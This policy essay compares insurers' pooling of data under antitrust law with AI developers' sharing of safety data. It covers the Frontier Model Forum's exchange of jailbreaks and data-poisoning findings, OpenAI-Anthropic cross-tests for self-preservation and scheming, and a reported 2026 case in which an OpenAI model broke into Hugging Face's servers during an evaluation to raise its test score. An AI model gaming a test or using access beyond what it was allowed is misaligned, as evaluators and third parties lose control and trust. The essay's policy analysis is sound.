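The best evidence comes from workers' compensation, where states abandoned bureau pricing at different times. Michigan is an early example. According to the Mackinac Center, a Michigan think tank, the state's insurance commissioner decided in 1934 that all insurers should file their rates jointly, to prevent price wars that might bankrupt them. By 1981, workers' compensation cost so much that legislators saw it as an obstacle to business, and they turned to price competition to lower the cost.

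Barkume and Ruser (2001), in *Deregulating Property-Casualty Insurance Pricing*, studied two changes that states made from the 1970s onward. Some states stopped requiring insurers to set prices together through a bureau. Others also dropped "prior approval", the rule that a regulator must accept an insurer's rates before the insurer can use them. Premiums fell by 13.7% in the long run in states that made both changes, while ending bureau pricing alone had only small effects.

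Barkume and Ruser also found that making both changes reduced workplace injuries by at most 8.2%. Regulation may have kept prices for dangerous and safe work too close together, so that once insurers could charge riskier employers more, those employers had a stronger reason to prevent accidents. Barkume and another researcher studied 19 states and found that premiums fell by an average of 9% in the first year after states lifted controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hitch in Workers' Comp Reform*.

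Thomason, Schmidle and Burton (2001), in *Workers' Compensation under Alternative Insurance Arrangements*, found a similar result in data from 48 jurisdictions between 1975 and 1995. They compared what employers paid under different rules, adjusting for benefit levels, injury rates and other differences between states. Under the strictest rules, every insurer had to use the same rates, which a bureau calculated and the state approved. Compared with those rules, employers paid about 11% less where bureaus published only loss costs and insurers needed no prior approval. Where insurers still needed approval, switching to loss costs made no clear difference.

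Prices were often higher under partial reforms. Where bureaus published full advisory rates and insurers could use their own rates without approval, costs were about 17% higher than under the strictest rules. Thomason and colleagues think that insurers expected regulators to hold prices down in the next hard market, so they kept prices high while they could, using the advisory rate as a common target. A loss cost doesn't give insurers a complete price to aim at.

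That explanation fits the results, but the evidence for it is indirect. Only 57 of the 908 yearly state records in the comparison came from states that used loss costs and did not require prior approval. States also chose when to deregulate, often in response to rising costs, so some of the later change in prices might have happened anyway. Thomason and colleagues doubt that any study will settle the question.

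Price control can also raise costs for reasons unrelated to bureaus. Danzon and Harrington (2001), in *Workers' Compensation Rate Regulation*, examined eight states from 1985 to 1991 and found that losses grew faster where regulators had held premiums too low. The effect was strongest in the residual market, which covers employers that no insurer will accept voluntarily. This makes it more plausible that much of the 13.7% saving came from ending prior approval. So the studies support loss costs as part of a wider reform, but they don't show that removing expenses and profit from a bureau's figures is enough to make insurers compete.

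California's experience shows that independent pricing has its own risks. In 1995, the state abolished its minimum rates for workers' compensation insurance, and the average premium fell by 26% in a year, to $2.59 per $100 of payroll. By 1999 it was $2.30, about a third below its level before the change. California Healthline's *Workers' Compensation Premium Rates on the Rise After Deregulation* puts the fall at nearly half. Insurers lost $2 billion on workers' compensation in the state in 1998.

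Prices then rose to $6.30 by late 2003, more than twice the national average. About two dozen insurers had failed or stopped selling policies, and a state-owned fund covered more than half the market. Consumer advocates blamed deregulation, although medical costs had also risen sharply. The state's rating bureau compiled statistics throughout, so a lack of shared data probably wasn't why insurers misjudged their prices.

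## Which other guardrails worked, and which failed?

Removing expenses and profit from a bureau's figures limits what competitors share. Other guardrails govern who inspects a data pool, who owns it, who may use it and whether its members report honestly. The best-tested guardrail is a British rule on how recent and detailed shared prices may be. Before accepting it, the regulator used real quotes to check whether insurers could still spot a competitor's price cut. Independent ownership and open access are sensible safeguards, but there is little evidence of how much they changed prices.

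Relying on insurers to report honestly failed badly without enforcement. American International Group (AIG) recorded $2.12 billion of workers' compensation premiums as other kinds of insurance, so its competitors paid part of its share of the industry's costs. Regulators began to investigate only after New York's attorney general came across the problem while looking into other matters.

### What state examiners check

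States license advisory organizations and can examine them, often under laws based on NAIC models. The models forbid insurers from agreeing with each other or with the organization that they must use its loss costs or policy forms. There is an exception for whatever the organization needs to collect comparable statistics, so it can tell members how to record a claim, but it can't tell them what to charge.

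State legislators still want this kind of oversight even where they would relax control of prices. NCOIL (2026), a national group of legislators who work on insurance, offers a model law for states that now review rates more strictly. One of the law's aims is to prohibit cooperation that tends to "substantially lessen competition or create monopolies". This makes sense because customers depend more on competition when the state controls prices less. The model law defines an advisory organization as one with five unrelated members, so a similar definition would not cover a pool of the four largest AI developers.

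The law doesn't always say how often examiners must visit. In California, according to FindLaw, the insurance commissioner may examine an advisory organization "as often as reasonable and necessary", or may instead accept a report from another state or from someone the NAIC designates. Sharing reports spares a national organization fifty inspections, but many states may then rely on one examiner's work. A fixed schedule doesn't guarantee oversight either, as Arizona's neglect of its title insurance bureau showed.

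A recent example is the Illinois Department of Insurance's *Market Conduct Examination Report of American Association of Insurance Services (AAIS)* (2022), which covers an ISO competitor founded in 1975. One recommendation was that AAIS track its IT work in a single tool to reduce the risk of inconsistent records. This is useful but has little to do with whether insurers are using AAIS to coordinate. However, one recommendation can't show how thorough the whole examination was.

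Regulators seem to want more from these examinations. The proposed 2027 tasks in NAIC's *Advisory Organization (D) Working Group* include revising the examination procedures, where necessary, to make them "more comprehensive and efficient". The group would also monitor whether advisory organizations take proper steps to ensure the quality of their data. Examinations are probably better at catching poor record-keeping than collusion, since insurers who collude privately have no reason to record it in the organization's files.

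### From insurers' association to data company

ISO's change of ownership dealt with collusion more directly. Insurers still controlled ISO in 1984, when Hartford and the reinsurers allegedly pressed it to rewrite the standard liability policy. Its present owner, Verisk, makes money by selling data and forms to as many insurers as possible, so it has little to gain from helping some insurers shut out others. This protection doesn't depend on a regulator noticing a breach, but it is incomplete because the largest insurers are valuable customers and can still press for changes that suit them.

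It is hard to measure how much the new ownership helped because the change came within a few years of the switch to loss costs and the *Hartford Fire* settlement, and any effect on prices could have come from any of the three. NCCI, where insurers still held most board seats in 2005, is of limited use as a comparison because states regulate workers' compensation prices differently.

Independent ownership also creates a new problem, because a company with outside shareholders has a reason to overcharge insurers for its services. When insurers owned ISO, they had no reason to overcharge themselves. It is also hard for a competitor to catch up with the largest pool, because a pool becomes more accurate as more insurers contribute, and that accuracy attracts still more insurers.

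The fees are probably a minor concern. By Thompson's figures, a typical insurer paid ISO only 0.15% of its premiums for general liability. Even if ISO tripled its fee and the insurer passed on the whole increase, customers would pay 0.3% more. A cartel that raised prices by 10% would cost them over 30 times as much.

Dependence on a single supplier is more worrying. Even without any conspiracy among insurers, a private owner could push customers toward a newer product by withdrawing the data behind an old form, as ISO did in the 1980s. Competitors such as AAIS offer some protection, but only if they have enough data of their own.

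### Europe's exemption and its expiry

European insurers had a safe harbor for pooling data until 2017. It was a "block exemption", by which the European Union declares a whole category of agreements lawful in advance if they meet certain conditions. The insurers' exemption dated from 1993, according to *Insurance Block Exemption Regulation expired*, a summary by the law firm Simmons & Simmons. It covered joint records of past claim costs and joint studies of how outside events might affect future claims. Those studies are close to the joint trending that American legislators have argued about.

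The main conditions on shared data were:

- The data had to be anonymous and aggregated.
- They could not indicate what insurers charged.
- Other insurers could obtain them on reasonable, affordable and non-discriminatory terms.
- They had to carry a statement that they were not binding, and insurers could not agree to stick to them.

The last condition resembles the American ban on requiring members to use a bureau's figures. The third goes further by protecting companies outside the group, which may need the data more than its members do.

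The exemption had covered four kinds of agreement. In 2010 the European Commission, which enforces the EU's competition rules, kept it only for data sharing and for the joint insurance of large risks such as nuclear accidents. In 2014 the Commission asked insurers what they would do without the exemption, what that would cost and how it would affect premiums. Most gave no figures, according to the Commission's *On the functioning of Commission Regulation (EU) No 267/2010* (2016). They argued more generally that legal uncertainty could discourage large insurers from sharing data with small ones.

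The Commission was unconvinced. It reasoned that if the data were as indispensable as insurers claimed, slightly less legal certainty would not stop them from cooperating. Its general guidelines for all industries also contained much the same principles, so insurers could use them to assess their own agreements. *European Commission Proposes Nonrenewal of the Insurance Block Exemption Regulation* (2016), by another law firm, Locke Lord, explains that the Commission thought the exemption unnecessary and did not want to restrict data sharing. The exemption expired on March 31, 2017.

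The Commission's reasoning has a gap because shared data can be indispensable to a small insurer but not to the large one that supplies most of it. The insurers had made this point, but they offered no evidence that large companies would withdraw. At least one major European data pool, in Ireland, was still operating in 2022, and the Commission complained that too few companies could join it.

AI developers should be careful about relying on the European guidelines, under which sharing aggregated data is unlikely to restrict competition "unless it takes place in a tight oligopoly", a market with only a few large sellers. The market for the most capable AI models is much closer to a tight oligopoly than most insurance markets are.

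### How old must a shared price be?

Besides pooling claims, British car insurers sent their prices to a software company, SSP, about six weeks before the prices took effect, so that brokers could quote them to customers. SSP passed the same information to the data company Experian, which put it into a product called WhatIf? Private Motor. About 55 insurers subscribed in 2007 and 2008.

The Office of Fair Trading's *Decision to accept binding commitments to modify a data exchange tool* (2011) describes how subscribers could see competitors' prices for the coming month two to three weeks early, while they still had time to change their own. They could also enter thousands of customer profiles that differed in only one respect, such as the driver's age, and work out a competitor's pricing formula. The European exemption did not cover the tool, because the data included prices.

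The Office of Fair Trading (OFT), then Britain's competition regulator, accepted five-year commitments from six insurers, Experian and SSP without deciding whether the exchange was illegal. (A seventh insurer had an immunity agreement that required it to stay out of the exchange.) The product could no longer show future prices. It could show prices less than six months old only if they were anonymous and averaged across at least five insurers.

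Averaging price data makes it harder for insurers to collude because it hides individual price cuts. Insurers that secretly agree to keep prices high need to know when one of them breaks the agreement, so that they can punish it. Suppose five insurers each charge £500 and one cuts its price to £400. The average falls by only 4%, to £480, and the others can't tell from it whether someone cheated or prices moved for ordinary reasons.

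The OFT tested this idea on monthly quotes that 21 insurers gave for 46,399 customer profiles in 2009. It calculated how large a price cut would have to be to stand out from normal variation. When it averaged five insurers' prices, a 20% cut by one of them was indistinguishable from normal variation for more than 95% of the profiles. When it looked only at the lowest price, a 10% cut was detectable more than half the time.

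The six-month limit was a compromise. The original proposal was 36 months, because some insurers said that their prices for many kinds of risk stayed the same for that long. But a new entrant with few claims of its own can use competitors' prices to help set prices for unfamiliar customers, and three-year-old prices would be a poor guide. The OFT found that 40% of quotes changed by at least 5% within three months, but it still thought three months was too short and chose six.

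The commitments also stopped insurers from using group averages to work out a single competitor's price. An insurer could ask for averages from a particular group of competitors, so it might have added one company to the group and calculated that company's price from the change in the average. Under the commitments, the group had to include at least 20 insurers or products, the insurer could normally change it only once a year, and it couldn't choose the group by price.

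This evidence is better than the evidence for most guardrails, because the regulator tested whether a specific kind of misuse would still be possible. But it ran the test before the new rules took effect, so the results don't show that drivers later paid less. Some coordination is also still visible in averages, because the average rises by 20% if all five insurers raise their prices by 20%.

One critic objected that insurers could check current prices on comparison websites. The OFT replied that insurers often charged different prices through brokers, and that a few website quotes would reveal little about prices for thousands of other customers. It also warned that the commitments fitted the facts of this case and might not suit others. The proposed Agri Stats settlement, for instance, would allow much newer data. Frontier developers would have difficulty meeting minimum group sizes because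 there are so few of them. If each developer could see only an average of five others, the pool would need at least six members, and there are far too few developers to form a comparison group of 20.

### The Irish database that kept competitors out

In Ireland, some insurers had access to too little data. The trade association Insurance Ireland runs Insurance Link, a database of individual claims that insurers use to detect fraud and check what customers tell them. An insurer without access may not discover that an applicant has hidden three accidents, and will then charge too little. If it raises all its prices to allow for such cases, it loses honest customers to competitors that can check.

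The European Commission formally charged Insurance Ireland in 2021 with arbitrarily delaying or in practice denying access to companies that weren't members. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU charges Insurance Ireland over data* (2021) reported that the application process was unpredictable and that some companies were delayed for several years. Business Post's *Insurance probe finds lobby group made it ‘difficult, if not impossible’* quoted Margrethe Vestager, the EU's competition chief, as saying that the association had made it "very difficult, if not impossible" to enter the market competitively. Insurance Ireland pointed out that the charges were not a final decision. The case ended in 2022 with binding commitments.

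The European Commission's press release *Antitrust* describes what the association agreed to do. Companies no longer have to join the association to use the database. An independent officer handles applications on a fixed timetable, and a company that is refused can appeal to an independent committee. Fees depend on costs and use. A trustee monitors compliance during the ten-year term. These details matter because an association can exclude a competitor without refusing it, by charging too much or taking years to reply.

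The case also shows the limits of hiring an independent operator. Under Insurance Ireland's *InsuranceLink Terms of Access Agreement* (2022), a Verisk company hosts and runs the database, but the association sets the conditions for using it. Without the commitments, its members could still influence who gets access. Vestager expected the changes to help new insurers enter and give drivers more choice, which is plausible but was only a prediction.

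### AIG and the cost of false reports

Companies that use a pool also have to contribute honestly. Insurance Link's terms require them to report every claim when a customer makes it. The association can send independent auditors at seven business days' notice, up to once every six months, and suspend a company that doesn't comply. American insurers report under "statistical plans", which specify how to classify premiums and claims. These plans are of little use if an insurer deliberately misclassifies its figures.

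For years, AIG recorded workers' compensation premiums as general liability or commercial car insurance. A joint examination by all fifty states and the District of Columbia found $2.12 billion of these misrecorded premiums, according to the report included in the Idaho Department of Insurance's *Consent Order*. States tax workers' compensation premiums at a higher rate, according to the Missouri Department of Commerce and Insurance (2012), so AIG paid less tax.

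It also avoided other costs that depended on those premiums, including its share of the losses on high-risk employers in the residual market. Suppose insurers collect $1 billion in workers' compensation premiums and must divide a $90 million loss in proportion to those premiums. A company that collects $200 million should pay $18 million. If it reports only $100 million, the reported total falls to $900 million, so the company pays $10 million and its competitors pay the other $8 million.

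AIG's competitors sued, and in 2012 a federal judge approved a $450 million settlement, according to Business Insurance (2012). That was about three times what the states collected, which was a $100 million fine and about $46.5 million in taxes and assessments. The competitors had good reason to sue because the false reports had cost them money. A pool of AI safety data would have less of this protection, since a developer that files a serious incident under a milder heading doesn't directly cost its competitors money.

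Whistleblowers had written much earlier to warn AIG's chief executive and chief financial officer, among others, but the misreporting continued. The examiners trace their work to New York's 2005 investigation, not to a routine check of AIG's statistics. They considered recalculating the price of each old policy but thought it would be futile, because too many years had passed and the necessary records were missing. Instead, they and AIG agreed on a formula to reassign the premiums, which moved about $100 million to Texas and about $95 million away from New York.

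The examiners also randomly sampled 100 contracts from the two AIG divisions the whistleblowers complained about. Of the contracts with good enough records to judge, more than 90% broke the rules on filing rates with the state, and most of those customers paid less than the filed rates. AIG claimed that such arrangements were common in the industry and produced supporting documents, but the examiners didn't test the claim. So the states required insurers to file their rates but didn't make sure that one of the largest insurers charged the rates it filed.

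The states scheduled another examination and threatened to fine AIG up to another $150 million if it broke its promises. It is hard to know how much the original penalty deterred anyone. The examiners had "significantly moderated" the consequences because the federal government had rescued AIG in the financial crisis and held a stake of nearly 80%. AIG had also replaced its board and senior management, so the fine fell largely on taxpayers rather than on the executives who had ignored the warnings.

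## What safety data do AI developers share now, and what holds back the rest?

The largest American AI developers share some safety data. Since March 2025, six companies have been able to exchange warnings about attacks, flaws and dangerous capabilities through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit. They appear to share much less about unreleased models or about harm their systems have caused. New laws require developers to report serious incidents to governments, but other developers get little of that information.

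Developers and their supporters often blame antitrust law for the gaps. The law does seem to have kept developers from planning a joint response to Chinese companies that copy their models. But it explains the shortage of incident data less well, because a company can publish its own records without agreeing on anything with a competitor.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. Its members do not include Elon Musk's SpaceXAI or any startup or smaller company, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. No Chinese developer belongs to it either.

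Sharing information was part of the Forum's purpose from the start, but its members didn't sign an agreement to do so until March 2025. Their experts and lawyers had spent the previous year working out what it should cover, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement is voluntary and covers three kinds of information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes:

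- **Vulnerabilities** are weaknesses in a model or its safeguards. Examples include jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its rules, and data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with training data.
- **Threats** are attempts to break into or manipulate a model. Members can share who is behind an attack and how it works.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone build a biological weapon.

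Members of the Frontier Model Forum may use the information they receive only for listed safety and security purposes. A developer that learns of a competitor's dangerous new capability could use the information to design a test for its own model, but not to plan a product. This rule is hard to enforce because employees can't forget what they have read. The online comment *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* points out that the full agreement isn't public. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether or how the Forum enforces the rule.

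The Frontier Model Forum works more like a warning service than a rating bureau. Its public accounts describe individual findings and tools but don't mention pooled failure rates. A warning service is probably the right choice, because there are so few serious incidents to count. By February 2026, members had exchanged vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum had also used the shared material to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, which could come from either a legitimate researcher or an attacker.

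The Forum says sharing has led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at its member companies. It doesn't say how many reports members have exchanged or which companies contributed them, so one or two members could be supplying nearly everything. Insurers, unlike Forum members, had to report under common statistical plans, yet AIG still misreported for years.

None of the three categories covers records of actual harm. A member could share the jailbreak behind an incident without describing what happened to the victims. The Forum treats formal incident reports as something companies send to governments, though it recommends that companies voluntarily share near misses and minor incidents that no law requires them to report.

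In May 2026 the Forum was still working to bring in other frontier developers. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a separate body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch by early 2027. It would reportedly set standards for reporting safety incidents, among other things (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). A standard format would make incident records easier to combine, but it is unclear from the reports whether members would see one another's records.

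### Sharing information about distillation

The Forum's best-known work in 2026 concerns distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that Google researchers developed the original technique in 2015 for image and speech recognition. Developers now often use it to create training data. They object when a competitor secretly sends their models huge numbers of requests, against their terms of service, to build a rival product. Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, explains in *The AI Security Landscape* that this "adversarial" distillation is also a safety problem because the new model acquires much of the original's ability but not its safeguards.

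In April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies were using the Forum to share information to help detect such attempts. This is a good use for pooled data because a company that wants to copy American models can spread its requests over many accounts and several developers, so that no single developer sees enough to be suspicious. Just Security lists clues that developers could compare, including account details, network origins and "hashed" prompts. A hash is a kind of digital fingerprint that lets two companies discover they received the same prompt without showing it to each other.

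Two months later, Meserole told a House subcommittee how limited this work was. According to the transcript in Hendrix's *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (2026), the Forum had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify distillation. Meserole said "We have not had a conversation" about how to stop it.

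The difference between detecting distillation and stopping it is much like the difference between insurers' loss data and their final rates. If three developers see the same evidence and each decides to close a suspicious account, they have shared data but acted independently, whereas if they agree to close it, they are jointly refusing to serve a customer. They might also agree to offer new models only to trusted partners at first, since a copier needs access to only one of several similar models. Just Security concedes that this could resemble an agreement to restrict output, which courts may treat as illegal per se. The members therefore had good reason to be careful about a joint response, but the law may not have required them to avoid the whole subject.

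### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

Developers have also shared evaluation data outside the Forum, most notably when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in the summer of 2025. Each company relaxed some of its external safeguards so the other could test how the models themselves behaved.

| | Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models | OpenAI's tests of Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|
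| Models | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini | Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 |
| What they tested | Flattery, self-preservation, help with misuse, undermining oversight | Obeying the right instructions, resisting jailbreaks, false answers, scheming |
| Main findings | o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse. | The Claude models were good at following the right instructions but less resistant to jailbreaks than o3 and o4-mini. |

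OpenAI also found that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of questions in one test of factual accuracy. OpenAI's own models answered more questions but also got more wrong. Which models look better depends on whether a developer counts only wrong answers or only refusals. A competitor may therefore notice a trade-off that a developer's usual tests don't measure.

The exercise was too small to work as a pool. OpenAI and Anthropic used different tests, so no one could add their figures together. Because they tested only public models, any flaw they found had already reached customers. Felstead expects more legal uncertainty around deeper collaboration that includes access to unreleased models. Still, the two companies ran and published these tests without any antitrust exemption. They also came close to a deal to stress-test each other's AI, according to The Information's *OpenAI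 and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*.

### What developers must report to governments

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents. The laws identify these models partly by how much computation was used to train them. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) gives the threshold as 10²⁶ operations in the two states and a tenth of that, 10²⁵, in the EU.

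| Law | When it applies | Deadline for reporting | What other developers receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | An annual summary of anonymous, aggregated information, starting in 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | 72 hours | An annual report by a new state office |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Since August 2025 | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets limits of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Nothing routinely |

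In California the reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which can pass them to other parts of government. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. New York's new office will be part of the Department of Financial Services, which also regulates insurance. In Europe the reports go to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

California's annual summary will probably help safety teams little. A developer that wants to prevent a failure needs to know how it happened, and aggregation removes most of that detail. The summary will also cover few incidents, because California defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially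 greater risk of catastrophe.

An alarming incident in the summer of 2026 might not have met that definition. An OpenAI model broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was evaluating it. The model was trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had to pause training. If nobody was hurt and the model didn't deceive OpenAI, California's rule may not have required a report. The European code is broader because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model.

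Evaluation data reach governments mainly by other routes. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new model, so competitors can read them too. Developers send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. Meserole says many developers also voluntarily share information with the U.S. government, including its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models.

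Mandatory reporting can even discourage voluntary sharing. The Forum warns that companies will tell other members less about a problem if doing so triggers a legal duty to report it. The Forum's members have an interest in keeping such duties narrow, since they would have to do the reporting, but the concern is reasonable. An engineer who describes a near miss to a competitor may create a written record that the company's lawyers would have wanted to review first.

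### Is antitrust law the main obstacle?

Just Security makes the strongest case that fear of antitrust law keeps developers from working together on safety, calling it "a central factor." It reports that employees of some leading developers often say off the record that in-house lawyers' antitrust concerns are a central reason. It also quotes a 2024 analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, which predicted that without guidance or a safe harbor, cautious company lawyers would allow little contact between ordinary employees of different developers.

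Antitrust review can discourage sharing even when the sharing is legal. Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak that probably works on a competitor's model. The quickest way to warn the competitor is to call someone there. If the researcher has to wait two weeks for a lawyer to approve the call, attackers may find the jailbreak first, and the researcher may not bother asking next time. A small company with no antitrust specialist may refuse to allow the call.

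Companies had similar fears about cybersecurity. In 2014 the federal antitrust agencies acknowledged that some companies were reluctant to share information about threats because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust law. The agencies said the law didn't prevent legitimate sharing, and Congress passed a specific exemption for it the next year.

A lawsuit has since given company lawyers another reason to worry. In September 2026, four consumers accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow down AI development. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that they based their complaint on the companies' public statements. The lawsuit is about an alleged agreement to delay development, not about sharing safety data, but a cautious lawyer could easily conclude that the companies should avoid discussing safety with each other.

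OpenAI has contradicted the claim that the law is the main obstacle. In September 2026 its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for an antitrust waiver, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Lehane had a strong reason to say this, because asking for a waiver would have suggested that the work already under way was illegal. But by then the Forum's members had been exchanging jailbreaks and threat information for more than a year under ordinary antitrust law.

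Antitrust law also can't explain why developers don't publish more on their own, since that requires no agreement with competitors. Google already publishes a quarterly report on how attackers use AI, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each published their findings on Chinese distillation in early 2026. Companies probably have another reason for leaving things out of reports they write alone.

Much of the evidence on both sides comes from people with an interest in the answer. Just Security's article discloses that its authors developed their own legislative proposal and advised the sponsors of a bill that would exempt some AI safety cooperation. Felstead also advocates legal reform. Meserole testified under oath and asked Congress for clear guidance, not an exemption, but the Forum is supported by its six member companies. On the other side, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley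 and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse". FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has also doubted the companies' sincerity, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. None of these sources compares what developers shared before and after a change in the law.

Meserole's testimony is the best evidence because it identifies a specific conversation that the members did not have. It supports the view that antitrust law delayed joint action against distillation. The off-the-record remarks are harder to assess because "Legal won't let us" is also a convenient excuse for a company that would rather not share.

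### Other reasons to keep data private

The Forum says that members will stop contributing if they fear "regulatory penalty, competitive disadvantage, or legal liability", and that uncertainty about what they may share makes this worse. Its list of what discourages sharing doesn't mention antitrust law by name.

Liability is an especially serious concern for incident data. Suppose a developer tells the Forum in March that its model sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, and the model harms a patient in June. The patient's lawyers could try to use the March report to prove that the developer knew of the danger. An antitrust exemption wouldn't prevent that. Meserole also asked for clarity about export controls, which can restrict the sharing of sensitive technology, and about whether the public could obtain information that companies give the government voluntarily.

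Trade secrets matter more for evaluation data. To explain how it found a flaw, a developer may have to reveal how its model works or how it tests for problems. The Forum's arrangements are supposed to protect intellectual property, but they can't stop a competitor's engineers from learning something useful.

Security is a better reason for secrecy than most. A collection of working jailbreaks would help criminals, and every company that receives a copy is another place it could be stolen from. The Forum keeps some of its tools private because publishing them would be dangerous. The possibility of theft also makes it risky to admit small companies with weak security, although they may need the warnings most. Companies worry about their reputations too. The online comment on the Forum suggests that lawyers and public relations staff may approve sharing research with other developers even when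 they wouldn't want the public to see it.

Commercial rivalry can also discourage sharing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), warns of a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". Axios compares the developers' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by not cooperating even though both would gain if they cooperated. Axios was writing about slowing down development, but the same problem can arise with sharing safety data. Suppose that a developer that reports a flaw loses 1 unit in staff time and competitive advantage, while its competitor gains 3. If both report their flaws, each gains 2. But whatever the other does, each is 1 unit better off keeping quiet, so both may keep quiet and gain nothing.

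Companies that deal with each other repeatedly can avoid this problem by refusing to help a member that never contributes. This works only if members can see who contributes, and it is easier with six members than with sixty. It works less well when one developer is far ahead of the others and has little to learn from them.

Rivalry can keep companies from sharing data even when the law allows it, as it did among New York's fire insurers and later among cyber insurers. AI developers have shared some findings sooner than either group did, perhaps because a jailbreak that works on one model often works on others. Reports of embarrassing accidents are less useful to competitors and more damaging to the company that shares them.

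## What does antitrust law already allow AI developers to share?

Antitrust law already lets AI developers warn each other about technical flaws. They can also share test results if they take some care, and they can probably adopt a common safety standard if the process is fair and every company stays free to exceed it. An agreement to delay the training or release of models is far riskier, because courts may treat it like price-fixing, and a good safety reason probably wouldn't make it legal.

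Some laws and procedures reduce the antitrust risk of sharing data, but they give little protection to developers who coordinate a delay. In the summer of 2026, the federal agencies were still replacing their withdrawn guidelines on cooperation between competitors. That September, four consumers sued leading developers over an alleged agreement to slow down.

### How courts judge an exchange of information

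The cardboard box case of 1969 left some doubt about whether exchanging prices was automatically illegal. In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), the Supreme Court said such exchanges can make a market more competitive, so courts should judge their effects case by case. The Court named the structure of the industry and the nature of the information as the most important factors.

A federal appeals court used a more detailed list in *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), a lawsuit that accused 14 oil and petrochemical companies of sharing salary data to hold down pay. The court considered:

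- whether a few companies dominate the market and offer much the same thing
- whether the information concerns prices and plans or something less sensitive
- whether it is current or old
- whether it is specific or only gives broad averages
- whether the people on the other side of the deal (in that case, workers) can see it too

The oil companies' data included current and planned pay. Employees couldn't see the data, and the companies allegedly met to discuss it. The court let the case go ahead.

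An exchange of information can itself violate antitrust law, and it can also help a plaintiff prove that the companies agreed on something worse. If three developers tell each other their planned release dates in May and all postpone their launches in June, the exchange makes it harder for them to call the postponements a coincidence.

Few companies lead the market for frontier models, which would make a judge suspicious. But the models differ from one another and improve every few months, so a secret understanding would be harder to maintain than one between makers of identical boxes. Much would also depend on what data the companies shared.

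The proposed Agri Stats settlement of May 2026 relies on similar factors. It limits how recent and detailed the meat processors' data can be and opens most of the information to buyers. These conditions suit price data better than safety warnings, because a warning about a working attack has to be recent and specific to be useful, and publishing it could help criminals. AI developers can't always make their data safe to share by delaying or averaging it, so they have to leave out anything about prices, customers or plans.

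| What developers do | What they reveal or restrict | How a court would probably judge it | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share a technical flaw | How an attack or failure works | Rule of reason | Low |
| Share test results on unreleased models | That a model exists, how good it is and perhaps when it is due | Rule of reason | Moderate, or high if the results reveal release plans |
| Agree on a common safety threshold | What a model must achieve before release | Rule of reason, if the standard is genuine | Moderate |
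| Agree to a coordinated delay | When customers get new products | Possibly the per se rule | High |

### Warning competitors about a flaw

Suppose a developer finds a jailbreak that gets its model to explain how to make a nerve agent. It tells its competitors how the jailbreak works, which safeguards failed and how it fixed the problem. They learn nothing about its prices or its next product, and their customers get safer models sooner. In 2014, the antitrust agencies said something similar about cybersecurity. They described threat information as typically very technical and unlike the prices and business plans that raise antitrust concerns.

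Incident reports are nearly as safe if they cover only what went wrong and why. The risk rises if they name customers or include sales figures. This is a problem for a pool meant to calculate failure rates, because it would need usage figures, which reveal a company's market share and growth. A warning service like the Frontier Model Forum doesn't need those figures.

Members of a pool could still face antitrust liability for shutting out a competitor. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), a case about a buying group for office-supply stores, the Supreme Court held that expelling a member is not automatically illegal unless the group has market power or controls something that competitors need. A small developer could probably compete without access to a few old jailbreaks. But if the pool became the only practical way to learn about dangerous attacks, its members would need a good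 reason to exclude a competitor, such as the competitor's weak security.

### Sharing results on unreleased models

Test results are more sensitive before a model is public. Suppose a developer plans to rush out a new model in March because it expects a competitor to launch in April. If it learns that the competitor's model has failed a biological weapons test and needs three more months of work, it can delay its own release and keep charging for its old model.

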